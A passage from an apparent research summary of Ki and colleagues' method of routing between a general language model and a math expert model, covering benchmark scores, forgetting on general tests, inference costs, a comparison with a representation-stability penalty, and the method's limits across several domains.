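| Llama 3.1 8B, OpenMath2 | 38.3 | 85.4 | 73.0 | 63.4 | 45.2 | 64.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math | 71.6 | 79.4 | 75.8 | 63.7 | 40.4 | 63.1 |

When each model was paired with its own expert, routing scored higher in mathematics than the expert alone and kept the general average no more than a point below the original model's. With Llama, though, the score on the harder school science questions fell from 71.7 to 65.3, while the other two general scores rose.

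The outside experts are more relevant to continual pretraining, because the other experts came from a short run of supervised fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-Math, which came from continued pretraining of a general Qwen model, lost 23 points on the general tests. Routing recovered nearly all of those points but lost almost half of the gain in mathematics. With OpenMath2, routing lost about a quarter of the gain.

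The system has to hold both models in memory, and it took 1.40 to 1.44 times as long to answer as the expert alone. Averaging the two models' predictions at every token took 1.89 to 2.25 times as long.

Ki and colleagues report no comparison with replay. One single-model method they tested adds a penalty to keep the model's internal representations stable. It nearly matched routing on Llama, scoring 59.0 in mathematics and 63.1 on the general tests, but scored only 44.8 and 52.6 on Gemma. Routing was more consistent across models, but a developer who gets good results from one model may not want to maintain two.

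Because the original model keeps the general skills, the expert can train on domain data alone. A developer working on a single domain therefore doesn't need to mix in general text to prevent forgetting, although some may still help the expert if domain data is scarce. Ki and colleagues paired each original model with one expert at a time. A developer who wants mathematics, code and finance would need either three experts in memory and a router that can choose among all four models, or one expert trained on all three domains, whose shares of the training data would again have to add up to 100%.
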